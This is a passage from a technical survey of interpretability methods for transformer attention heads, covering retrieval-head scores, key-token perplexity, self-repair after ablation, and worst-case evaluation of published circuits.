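A position curve gives a separate average for each position, but each point is still an average over documents. At position 3,000, one document may be repeating a name while another introduces a new one. The rising induction curve could therefore mean that repeats become more common, that each repeat depends more on the heads, or both. The curve doesn't show which of these is true or how concentrated the damage is. If the heads matter mainly for rare repeated pairs, most of the damage may fall on a few tokens.

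Splitting the tokens at each position by whether they complete an earlier pair, and by how rare that pair is in general, would separate these cases. But looking only at tokens that continue a repetition would leave out the places where induction misleads the model, such as the first "Mrs Potter". In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood Research avoided this by selecting examples based on the current token instead of the next one. It kept predictions that follow a token on a fixed list, which was designed to favour tokens after which induction helps much more than general pair statistics do. It didn't check whether induction gave the right answer, so the sample includes failures. An average over this sample is more informative than one over all text, but it still combines the gain on "Dursley" with the harm on "Potter". Measuring them separately requires a second split, by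 whether the next token continued the repetition.

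## Retrieval heads in long contexts

Retrieval heads find a piece of information anywhere in a long text and copy it into the model's answer. Induction heads also copy from earlier text, but a retrieval head can matter for a fact that appeared only once, tens of thousands of tokens back. Suppose that in a text of 30,000 tokens, removing such a head raises the loss by 3 nats on each of the ten answer tokens that state the fact. The average loss then rises by only 0.001 nats, even though the model can no longer give the answer.

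### The needle test and the retrieval score

Wu, Wang and colleagues identified these heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024). The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. One of their needles was the claim that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

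While the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is the same as the one the model is writing. If *g_h* is the set of tokens that head *h* copies in this way and *k* is the set of tokens in the needle, the head's retrieval score on one test is

$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with 20 context lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten positions for the needle. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 models they tested, 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

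They then masked the highest-scoring heads and repeated the test with new needles. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, masking retrieval heads also lowered the score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%.

These models are several generations old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The score is still in use. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a study aimed at improving models through their retrieval heads, starts from the same definition.

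The measured importance of these heads depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested Mistral on MMLU and two other question sets. When the model gave only the answer, masking retrieval heads had little effect, probably because it could rely on knowledge stored in its weights. When it reasoned in writing first, masking them substantially hurt performance because it had to keep referring back to the question and its own earlier steps. A researcher who ranked heads by answer-only accuracy would therefore find retrieval heads dispensable.

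### Heads that copy only part of the needle

The retrieval score is also an average, over needle tokens and tests, so it too can hide uneven behaviour. A head that copies one token of a 15-token needle in every test scores 0.067, below the threshold of 0.1. A head that copies the whole needle in one test out of 15 and nothing in the others gets the same score.

To distinguish such cases, Wu and colleagues also measured activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one needle token. The frequency is 1 for the head that always copies one token and 0.067 for the head that rarely copies the whole needle. Twelve heads were active in every test in a version of Llama-2-7B trained for long contexts, and 36 were in Yi-6B-200K. Weaker heads copied only certain tokens, such as "in Dolores Park", or only in certain contexts.

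The errors after masking are consistent with this explanation. With the strongest heads masked, the model gave incomplete answers, for example mentioning the sandwich but leaving out the park. With more heads masked, it invented an answer, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. But activation frequency shows only that a head attends to the right token at the right moment. Testing whether the model depends on one of the weaker heads for "Dolores Park" would require removing that head alone and measuring the loss on those tokens.

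### Why ordinary text is a poor test

In most text, nearby words are enough to predict the next token, so a model can lose its long-range retrieval with little change in its average loss. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, measured how many tokens need distant text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, so it has the same weakness as the average. For each token *x_i*, they computed the difference between its log-probability given the full context and given only the last *K* tokens:

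$$\text{LSD}(x_i) = \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) - \ln p(x_i \mid x_{i-K},\dots,x_{i-1})$$

In a collection of US government reports, most tokens had a difference below 0.5 nats. Fewer than 10% had a difference above 2 nats, meaning the full context made the token at least 7.4 times as likely.

Fang and colleagues then measured perplexity only on "key tokens". A token qualifies if its long-short difference exceeds 2 nats and its log-probability given the full context is above −2, a probability of about 0.135. The second condition excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with all the relevant text. They used a large model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, to select these tokens in 50 reports of up to 32,000 tokens, with *K* set to 4,096. They then compared various long-context models' perplexity on these tokens with the models' scores on three sets of long-context tasks. Lower perplexity is better,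 so a perfect measure would have a correlation of −1.

| Tokens that count | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens equally | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| All tokens, with more weight on those that benefit from long context | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Key tokens only | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

Giving the relevant tokens extra weight helped much less than excluding the rest, possibly because the rest still held most of the total weight. In the weighting scheme that Fang and colleagues used for training, a token can count at most five times as much as one that gains nothing from long context. As a rough calculation under the same limit, even if a tenth of all tokens had the maximum weight and the others a weight of 1, the others would still hold 64% of the total.

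These correlations compare whole models, so they are only indirect evidence about heads. But they show that an average over all tokens can miss an ability that an average over a few tokens measures well. In one of Fang and colleagues' failed variants, each model selected its own key tokens. The measure no longer distinguished good long-context models from poor ones, probably because a poor model's selection then left out the tokens it couldn't predict. An ablation experiment should therefore use the intact model to select the tokens, because the ablated model's selection would leave out the tokens it had lost the ability to predict.

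Distant text is also useful for some of the other 90% of tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) tested several doublings of the context length between 2,000 and 64,000 tokens and found that, in almost all settings, the loss fell on more than 40% of tokens. It also rose on many tokens, though fewer. Many of these changes may be tiny, since the count ignores their size.

The average loss would be an even worse guide to retrieval heads if other heads helped slightly on many tokens. Such a head can rank above one that retrieves a few facts, as with heads A and C in the constructed example.

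### Gates trained only on passkeys

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, avoided this problem by creating text in which every token they scored required recalling something from much earlier. A model normally stores a record of every earlier token for every head, but many heads, which they call "streaming heads", attend mostly to recent tokens and the first few in the text. They wanted to save memory by deleting these heads' records of all other tokens. They defined a retrieval head as one that significantly changes the model's output when restricted to recent and initial tokens.

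They found the retrieval heads as follows:

1. They inserted ten random sequences of 32 words, called passkeys, at random places in a long book text, and asked the model to repeat all ten at the end.
2. They gave each head a gate α that mixes two versions of its output, α × (full attention) + (1 − α) × (streaming attention). During this search, streaming attention covered the first 128 tokens and the most recent 256.
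3. They started every gate at 1, so the model initially worked as usual, and kept all its original weights fixed.
4. They trained the gates for 2,000 steps to keep the model's final internal vectors close to the original ones while making the gates as small as possible.
5. They chose a threshold for the gates. Heads above it kept full attention, and heads below it became streaming heads.

The training objective in step 4 was

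$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j \in \text{passkeys}} \left\lVert H^{(i)}_{\text{full}}[j] - H^{(i)}_{\text{mixed}}[j]\right\rVert^2 + 0.05\sum_h |\alpha_h|$$

where *N* is the number of training texts and *H*[*j*] is the last layer's vector at position *j*. The sum over *j* covers only the passkeys that the model repeats at the end. A change to any other token adds nothing to the loss, so a head that helps slightly throughout the book has no advantage over one that only recalls the passkeys. In models where several heads share one record of earlier tokens, the whole group gets one gate.

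When Xiao and colleagues instead trained the gates on ordinary text, with a loss on every token, Mistral-7B retrieved hidden passkeys much less accurately. This supports their explanation that too few tokens in natural text need distant recall, but the comparison favours their method because the test closely resembled its training task.

Tasks unlike the passkey test provide better evidence. On most tasks in LongBench, which includes natural documents, a Llama 2 model with full attention in 25% of its heads performed about as well as the original. A Llama 3 model needed 50%, partly because its heads share records in groups. The passkey test therefore seems to select heads that are useful for more than copying random words. But these percentages are far larger than the 3% to 6% of heads that Wu and colleagues found, and a selection this large can include many useful heads even if the passkey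 test ranks them low.

The gates also measure a narrower effect than ablation does. Closing a gate stops a head from attending to the middle of the text but leaves its local attention intact, so a streaming head may still be essential for predicting ordinary words.

### Heads that write a different word from the one they read

The retrieval score of Wu and colleagues also misses heads that transform what they find. When the model answers a question about a person, a head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write a vector that raises the logit of the name "Yuki". The score does not count this as retrieval because the token the head attends to differs from the one the model generates. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) proposes LOCOS, a score that instead measures what a head writes.

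When the model is about to write the correct answer token *y* at step *t*, position *j* in the text contributes

$$\phi_{t,j} = A_{tj}\; u_y^{\top} W_O W_V\, x_j$$

to that token's logit through the head. Here *A_tj* is the head's attention to position *j*, and *u_y* is the row of the model's final matrix that corresponds to *y*. A head can attend strongly to the needle and still contribute nothing if its output doesn't point towards the answer. In Gema and colleagues' illustration, one head gives the phrase 30% of its attention and adds almost nothing to the correct logit, while another gives it 8% and adds 1.3.

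The score then compares the needle with the rest of the text. If the needle has *n* tokens and the head can attend to *N* positions at step *t*, the contrast is

$$c_t = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j} - \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}$$

The factor before the second sum scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle, so a head that raises the answer's logit equally from every position gets a contrast of zero. The final score is the average of *c_t* over all correct answer tokens in the tests that the model passes.

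Gema and colleagues used NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question and the relevant sentence share few words. They scored answers by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with all its heads intact. The table gives its scores after they ablated the top heads in each ranking.

| Ranking method | After 5 heads | After 50 heads |
|---|---|---|
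| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Wu and colleagues' score, measured on literal needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Wu and colleagues' score, measured on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

The score stayed between 0.358 and 0.402 when random heads were ablated. Ablating the LOCOS heads left recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic close to normal, so the fall to zero was not due to a general loss of ability.

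Gema and colleagues also tried a version of LOCOS that still compares the needle with other text but uses attention weights instead of logit contributions. Ablating its top 50 heads lowered the test score to 0.148. More than half of the gap between LOCOS and the older head score on the same tests therefore comes from how the method compares positions, and the rest comes from looking at the head's output. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention version found heads whose removal did more damage, with a test score of 0.118 after 20 ablations, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

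Choosing heads that raise the correct logit and then finding that the answer gets worse without them is somewhat circular. Gema and colleagues therefore ablated heads that contribute strongly to the correct logit, but mostly from outside the needle. Performance stayed near normal, which is good evidence that the source of the contribution matters.

Their ablation is also milder than the mean ablation of a head's output. They replaced each head's query, the vector that determines where it attends, with an average query. The head still copied from the text, but the position it copied from no longer depended on the current question.

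LOCOS averages over answer tokens, so it can miss a head that greatly raises the correct logit on only a few of them. Gema and colleagues also ranked the heads of Qwen3-8B by activation patching, a causal test related to resample ablation, and only two of its top ten heads were also in the LOCOS top ten. They therefore describe the LOCOS heads as important as a group, not individually. The group ablations don't show what each head does alone.

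### Five needle tests and one ranking

A natural safeguard is to use several kinds of retrieval test and keep a head if it matters on any of them. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used several tests, but its ranking favours heads that matter on all of them. The aim was to replace most of the attention heads in Qwen3-1.7B with a more efficient mechanism that compresses earlier text into a fixed amount of memory, and to keep ordinary attention where exact recall requires it.

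For retrieval, they took five needle tasks from the RULER test set, three with one needle and two with several, and made eight pairs of prompts for each. The prompts in a pair differ only in the answer, for instance in one long number. Tan and colleagues ran the model on the original prompt *x* but replaced one head's output with its output on the altered prompt *x′*. If *m* is the gap between the logits of the correct and altered answers, the head's effect is

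$$\text{IE}_h = \frac{m(x) - m(x;\, h \leftarrow x')}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

This effect is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and 1 if it does as much damage as changing the whole prompt. They held the outputs of later heads fixed so that those heads couldn't compensate. They also traced which earlier heads supply the heads that write the answer, and scored each head by the larger of its two effects.

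They then averaged this effect over the prompts and multiplied it by a consistency factor κ, the fraction of the five tasks on which the head's effect is at least 0.01. They combined retrieval with other abilities by rescaling each ability's scores and taking a weighted mean.

The consistency factor κ lowers a specialised head's score a second time, after averaging has already lowered it. Suppose a head has an effect of 0.5 on one task and none on the other four. Its average is 0.1 and its κ is 0.2, so its score is 0.02. A head with an effect of 0.02 on every task has a κ of 1 and also scores 0.02. The plain average would score the specialised head five times as high as the other, and the maximum 25 times as high. A union rule that keeps any head with an effect of at least 0.01 on one or more tasks would keep both.

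Favouring consistent heads is sensible when only eight prompts represent each task, because one large effect may be due to chance. But the model may then lose a head that one kind of retrieval depends on. Repeating the measurement on more prompts for that task would show whether the effect is real.

The selection worked well on the kinds of task that Tan and colleagues used to choose the heads. They compared their model with one that kept the same number of heads, chosen by a fixed rule in every layer, and trained both after the replacement. On single-needle tests of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens, accuracy was 81.7% with the selected heads and 62.6% with the fixed choice. On tests with several needles, it was 25.9% and 13.7%. Both comparisons use the same five kinds of task as the selection, though in much longer texts, so they can't show whether the procedure found the heads that other kinds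 of retrieval need.

### How the choice of tokens affects the result

All of these methods average over chosen tokens instead of ordinary text. A head that acts only on other tokens scores zero, however important it is there. If the chosen tokens cover only facts that the model must repeat word for word, a successor head will appear unimportant, and so may a head that turns "Eiffel Tower" into "Yuki".

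Neither LOCOS nor the older score identified the most important heads for every task. Gema and colleagues ablated the top 50 heads from each ranking in six models and tested them on two further sets of questions. MuSiQue requires the model to combine facts from several paragraphs, and BABILong requires it to follow an object as people move it around. In Qwen3-8B, ablating the LOCOS heads lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. But in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, ablating the older score's heads lowered MuSiQue accuracy more. In three of the six models, ablating the older score's heads slightly raised accuracy on BABILong.

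Key tokens from long documents are a poor choice when the task doesn't need distant text. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares measures for judging styles of written reasoning in Gemma-3 4B, using texts that fit in a small context. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, while two versions of key-token perplexity had 0.60 and 0.62.

Measuring only selected tokens also leaves less data. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) compares model designs by key-token perplexity and skips texts with fewer than ten key tokens, because their perplexity was often unstable and sometimes extremely large. With ten tokens, an extra 10 nats of loss on one of them raises the average by 1 nat and multiplies the perplexity by 2.7. In a head study, that token may be where the head matters most, so pooling key tokens across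 many documents is better than discarding documents that have few.

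## Self-repair and the tokens where a head acts most strongly

When we remove a head, later components may make up for part of what it did, so a small change in loss on a token doesn't prove the head did little there. For this reason, Tan and colleagues held the outputs of later heads fixed in their retrieval tests.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow two definitions from causal inference. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when the rest of the model runs on and responds freely. For the direct effect, every other component keeps its normal output. If the two differ, later components have reacted. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between them:

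$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct contribution to that logit. In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

If the logit had fallen by the full 0.5, there would have been no repair. If it had risen by 0.1, the model would have overcorrected. A fall of 0.8 would have meant that later components contributed less to the logit without the head's output, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

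### Compensation on gift and factual prompts

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 Small on the gift prompts, where three heads, the "name movers", copy the recipient's name into the answer. In the intact model, the correct name leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three name movers changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

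McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair on this task comes from copy suppression. Let *x_c* be a later component's contribution to the correct name's lead in the intact model, and *y_c* its contribution once the name movers are gone. The component's share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

L10H7 and L11H10, the two main copy-suppressing heads, account for 39% of the self-repair. Without the name movers' prediction they have less to suppress, so they lower the right answer's score less. Backup heads instead attend to the names and copy them, because the name movers' output, which normally steers their attention away from the names, is missing.

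L11H10 acts as a backup for L10H7. If we ablate L10H7, the model still strongly predicts the repeated word, and L11H10 suppresses that word more than usual. McDougall and colleagues cut L10H7's indirect routes to the output and left its direct effect in place. The loss rose about twice as much as when they also left the route to L11H10 intact.

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a much larger model, Chinchilla 7B, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They resample-ablated whole attention layers, one at a time, and tracked the logit of the model's preferred answer. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution to that logit, and later neuron layers that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model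 was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, so dropout can't be the only cause of self-repair.

The compensation was also quite predictable at some layers. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts. But the prompts are all short factual statements, and the result is for a whole layer, which contains many heads.

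### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated one head at a time on text from the Pile. They tested Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B, three sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-7B. They used a million tokens for each Pythia model and each of the two smaller GPT-2 models, and fewer for the largest GPT-2 model and Llama-7B.

For each head, they averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. They chose these tokens because heads had significant direct effects on only a few tokens. Averaging over all tokens would have mixed self-repair where the head had a large effect with noise from tokens where it had almost none.

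On the tokens where they act most strongly, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, though the amount differed greatly between heads in the same layer. In early layers, breakage was common because many later components depend on those heads' output. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed repair, although no head or neuron comes after them because that model runs each layer's attention heads and neurons in parallel.

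The variation within a single head was even larger. Rushing and Nanda plotted direct effect against change in logit on 5,000 individual tokens for four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads showed repair on average, but on single tokens it ranged from almost none to more than the head's whole direct effect. Another head, L20H14, had substantial direct effects that barely correlated with the logit changes, so the logit changes alone gave little indication of where this head was writing towards the correct token.

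### Repair by the final normalisation

The repair in the last layer comes from normalisation. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scale *S* proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number *S′* and everything else in the stream counts for more. For a head with nothing after it but this step, Rushing and Nanda derive

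$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change of scale undoes more than half of the expected fall of 0.5. In one head of Pythia-160M, chosen because it shows the effect well, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of the top tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

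Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect across models and layers. They computed this percentage separately for each of the top 2% of tokens and capped it between 0 and 100%. Without the cap, and over all tokens, the averages were so extreme that their plot runs from −15,000% to 15,000%. They point out that the capped figure may partly mean that normalisation outweighs the direct effect on 30% of the tokens. Elsewhere the paper describes the figure as up to 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The figure is best read as evidence that normalisation matters for self-repair.

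Normalisation can also restore much of the correct token's logit without reversing much of the rise in loss, because it rescales the wrong tokens' logits too. In the example above, suppose the only serious rival has a logit of 14 and the head doesn't affect it. Without rescaling, removing the head narrows the correct token's lead from 1 to 0.5, and the loss rises by 0.161 nats. With rescaling, the lead is 0.51 and the loss rises by 0.157 nats. Rescaling therefore reverses 58% of the drop in the correct token's logit, but only about 2% of the rise in loss. It helps more when the rivals' logits are far below the correct one.

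### Repair by a few neurons

Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally oppose the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda looked for such neurons in the last neuron layer of four models. They ablated one head in each model, again using the head's top 2% of tokens. In Llama-7B, the neuron that contributed most to the repair, out of 11,008, restored 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

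They reasonably give no overall share for these neurons, since many other neurons also change slightly, in both directions, and the few largest repairs can add up to more than the total. Which neurons repair a head also varies with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens where the last neuron layer or the rest of the model repaired the head most.

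### Measurements in newer models

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it does. They say that later components already oppose the head or neuron in the intact model, and that ablation only removes this opposition. They asked Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons step by step from their normal value to their value on the opposite statement and measured how later components responded.

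Most responses were close to a straight line, without the threshold expected of a backup that switches on only after a failure. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the original signal. On the gift prompts, seven of the ten GPT-2 Small heads that the intervention could reach also followed a line, and all seven opposed the signal. This is good evidence that, on these two tasks, the opposition is present even without a failure. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, and they measured only one position per prompt, so the result is weak evidence about repair in ordinary text.

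Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation. This doesn't contradict the 30% from Rushing and Nanda, because removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's value for its value on another statement doesn't necessarily shorten it.

Other work suggests that compensation has more than one form. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares removing a group of retrieval heads in Pythia-410M with blocking only their direct input to selected later heads. Copy-suppressing heads responded to the block, but backup heads responded only to the full removal. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair among attention scores in Gemma-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Training can also change the strength of self-repair. In *Neuroplasticity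 and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), the repair of one name mover grew steadily for a while during fine-tuning on the gift task.

Components also commonly oppose each other without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's output in five of seven model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 layers did this on a newline and 7.6 on the word "sustainability", and the count rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of context. When they removed a layer's output, the next layer tended to write in the missing direction, most strongly early in the network. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the repair seen there. Patrawala and colleagues compared vector directions and didn't measure loss, but their counts give a reason to expect compensation to vary with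 the kind of token and its position.

### What compensation does to the tail

Self-repair shrinks a head's largest measured effects, but whether it makes the effects look more even across tokens depends on how the repair is distributed. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1 logit on 2% of tokens and none elsewhere. If later components restore 70% of that effect on each of those tokens, the remaining effect is 0.3 logits, but the top 1% of tokens still account for half of the total.

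If they instead restore everything on 70% of those tokens and nothing on the rest, the remaining effect is 1 logit on 0.6% of tokens. The mean is still 0.006 logits, as with even repair, but the top 1% of tokens now account for all of it. Uneven repair can therefore make a head look more specialised than it is. The tail share falls only if repair is proportionally greater where the head acts most strongly.

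Ablation itself can add to the spread in effects across prompts. Ahmad and colleagues show that setting a neuron to a fixed value shifts its activation by very different amounts on different prompts, relative to the activation difference that carries the answer. If the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, zeroing it on the true statement shifts it by 1.5 times that difference. If the activations are 2.2 and 1.8, the shift is 5.5 times the difference. A large effect in the second case could be mostly what Li and Janson call spoofing.

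### Two ways to choose the top tokens

Because of this unevenness, the tokens with the largest direct effects and those with the largest total effects can be quite different. A constructed example with four tokens shows how:

| Token | Direct effect of the head (logits) | Self-repair | Change in the correct logit after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
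| 4 | 0 | −1.5 (breakage) | −1.5 |

The top two tokens are 1 and 2 by direct effect, and 4 and 2 by damage. Selecting by damage favors tokens where compensation failed or where later components used the head's output, so it would understate how much repair usually occurs. Selecting by direct effect misses token 4, along with most of what previous-token heads do for induction.

Even without self-repair, the two selections would differ if we measured damage by the increase in loss. Suppose a head adds 2 to the correct token's logit and only one other token competes with it. If the intact model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, removing the head raises the loss by 1.43 nats. If the probability is 0.99, the loss rises by only 0.06 nats. The top 2% of tokens by direct effect may include many where the model is already this confident, because a head often writes most strongly where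 other components also raise the correct logit.

We should select tokens by the change in loss under ablation to find out which predictions depend on a head, but direct effect is better for finding out what the head writes. Recording both for every token takes little extra computation, since the intact run already supplies the direct effect. We can then look for compensation at tokens where the direct effect is large but ablating the head raises the loss only slightly.

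Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about how self-repair affects rankings of heads. They argue that the importance of components is "extremely heavy-tailed", so losing a fraction of each score rarely changes which components stand out. Their argument concerns differences between components, not between tokens, and they accept that it can fail on narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete.

The backups are even easier to miss than the heads they replace. Gong and colleagues tested how well various scores identify the eight backup heads on the gift prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scoring each head by the effect of ablating it alone achieved 0.60, while scoring it by how much that effect grew after the name movers were removed achieved 0.94. Taking the maximum or tail mean of single-head ablation effects would not reveal a fully dormant backup, because it has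 no effect on any token until something else fails.

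## Worst-case tests of circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim performs a particular task, such as naming the recipient of a gift. To test the claim, they ablate everything outside the circuit, rather than removing one head at a time. If the claim is right, the model's predictions on that task should barely change.

Researchers usually judge this agreement by an average. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines a circuit's faithfulness as the expected difference between circuit and model over the task's dataset. A circuit can score well on this measure even if it fails badly on one prompt in a hundred. Such a failure means that something outside the circuit matters on that prompt, but it doesn't show which head is responsible. The prompts also come from fixed templates, so these tests are only indirect evidence of how single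 heads behave in ordinary text.

### Three circuits and a million pairs of prompts

To look for such failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested three published circuits:

- In the gift task, known in the literature as indirect object identification, GPT-2 Small must name the recipient.
- In the docstring task, a four-layer model with attention heads but no neurons must name the next parameter in the description of a Python function.
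- In the greater-than task, GPT-2 Small must complete a range of years with a later year.

These circuits are sets of connections between components, so a head can be partly inside one. Each test uses a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt from the same template, with different names, parameters or years. For every connection outside the circuit, the researchers subtracted the sending component's clean output from the receiving component's input and added its output on the corrupted prompt. This is resample ablation applied to single connections. They then measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the full model *M* and the circuit *C*:

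$$D(x, \tilde x) = D_{KL}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,\tilde x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the clean prompt and *x̃* the corrupted one. For each task, they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and tested all one million pairs. The researchers who found the circuits had used more closely matched pairs. In the gift task, for example, the two prompts had the same place and object and differed only in the names. An appendix reports results for a million matched pairs per task.

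| Task | Pairs | Mean KL (nats) | 99th percentile | Maximum | 99.99th percentile, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | freely mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 4.17 |
| Docstring | freely mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 4.61 |
| Greater-than | freely mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 2.71 |
| Gift | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 8.92 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 6.37 |
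| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 7.45 |

If the model is certain of the recipient's name, a divergence of 0.59 nats means the circuit gives that name a probability of 55%. At 5.15 nats the probability is about 1 in 170, and at 14.64 nats it is about 1 in 2.3 million.

### Bad worst cases without a heavy tail

With freely mixed pairs, the worst cases are bad mainly because the typical case is bad too. In a normal distribution, the 99.99th percentile lies 3.72 standard deviations above the mean. The corresponding figure is slightly higher for the gift and docstring circuits and much lower for the greater-than circuit, so these tails are mild or thin. The published percentiles imply that the worst 5% of gift pairs account for only 8% to 9% of the total divergence.

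Matched pairs have much lower averages than mixed pairs, but the worst gift pair is 15 times as bad as the mean, while the worst mixed pair is about three times as bad. The 99.99th percentiles for matched pairs are also far above that of a normal distribution and closer to that of an exponential distribution, which is 8.2 standard deviations above the mean. The worst 5% of gift pairs account for 16% to 24% of the total, compared with 20% for an exponential distribution. Even this is much less concentrated than the effect of L10H7 on web text, where 5% of completions accounted for half of the benefit.

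Whether mixing the pairs freely is fair depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that the published account of the gift circuit involves only names, so a change of place or object shouldn't matter. But with mixed pairs, the components outside the circuit carry information about a different scene, and the circuit's heads may never have received such a mixture in training. Li and Janson would call the resulting damage "spoofing". The rise in the mean from 0.59 to 5.15 nats shows that the circuit's performance depends heavily on what the rest of the model carries. This limits the explanation, but it isn't necessarily evidence that the circuit is missing an essential head.

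### Kisses, necklaces and a parameter called "file"

The worst prompts look ordinary. Six of the ten worst mixed pairs in the gift task involve a kiss or a necklace, although the template has eight objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in normal contexts and become active when the gift is romantic. An attention head that behaved this way would have low average importance on the task and could easily be left out of the circuit.

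The ten pairs contain only six different clean prompts, however, and the same kiss between Justin and Erica appears four times. Three of the six prompts involve a basketball, including the one in the worst pair. The matched pairs are better evidence, since seven of the ten worst involve a kiss or a necklace and all ten have different clean prompts. In nine of those ten, the circuit wrongly predicts the giver with high confidence. Across all the mixed pairs, the circuit also does especially badly on kisses and necklaces, though it does badly on some other objects too. No one has yet identified a head that responds to romance, and the researchers leave the mechanism to future work.

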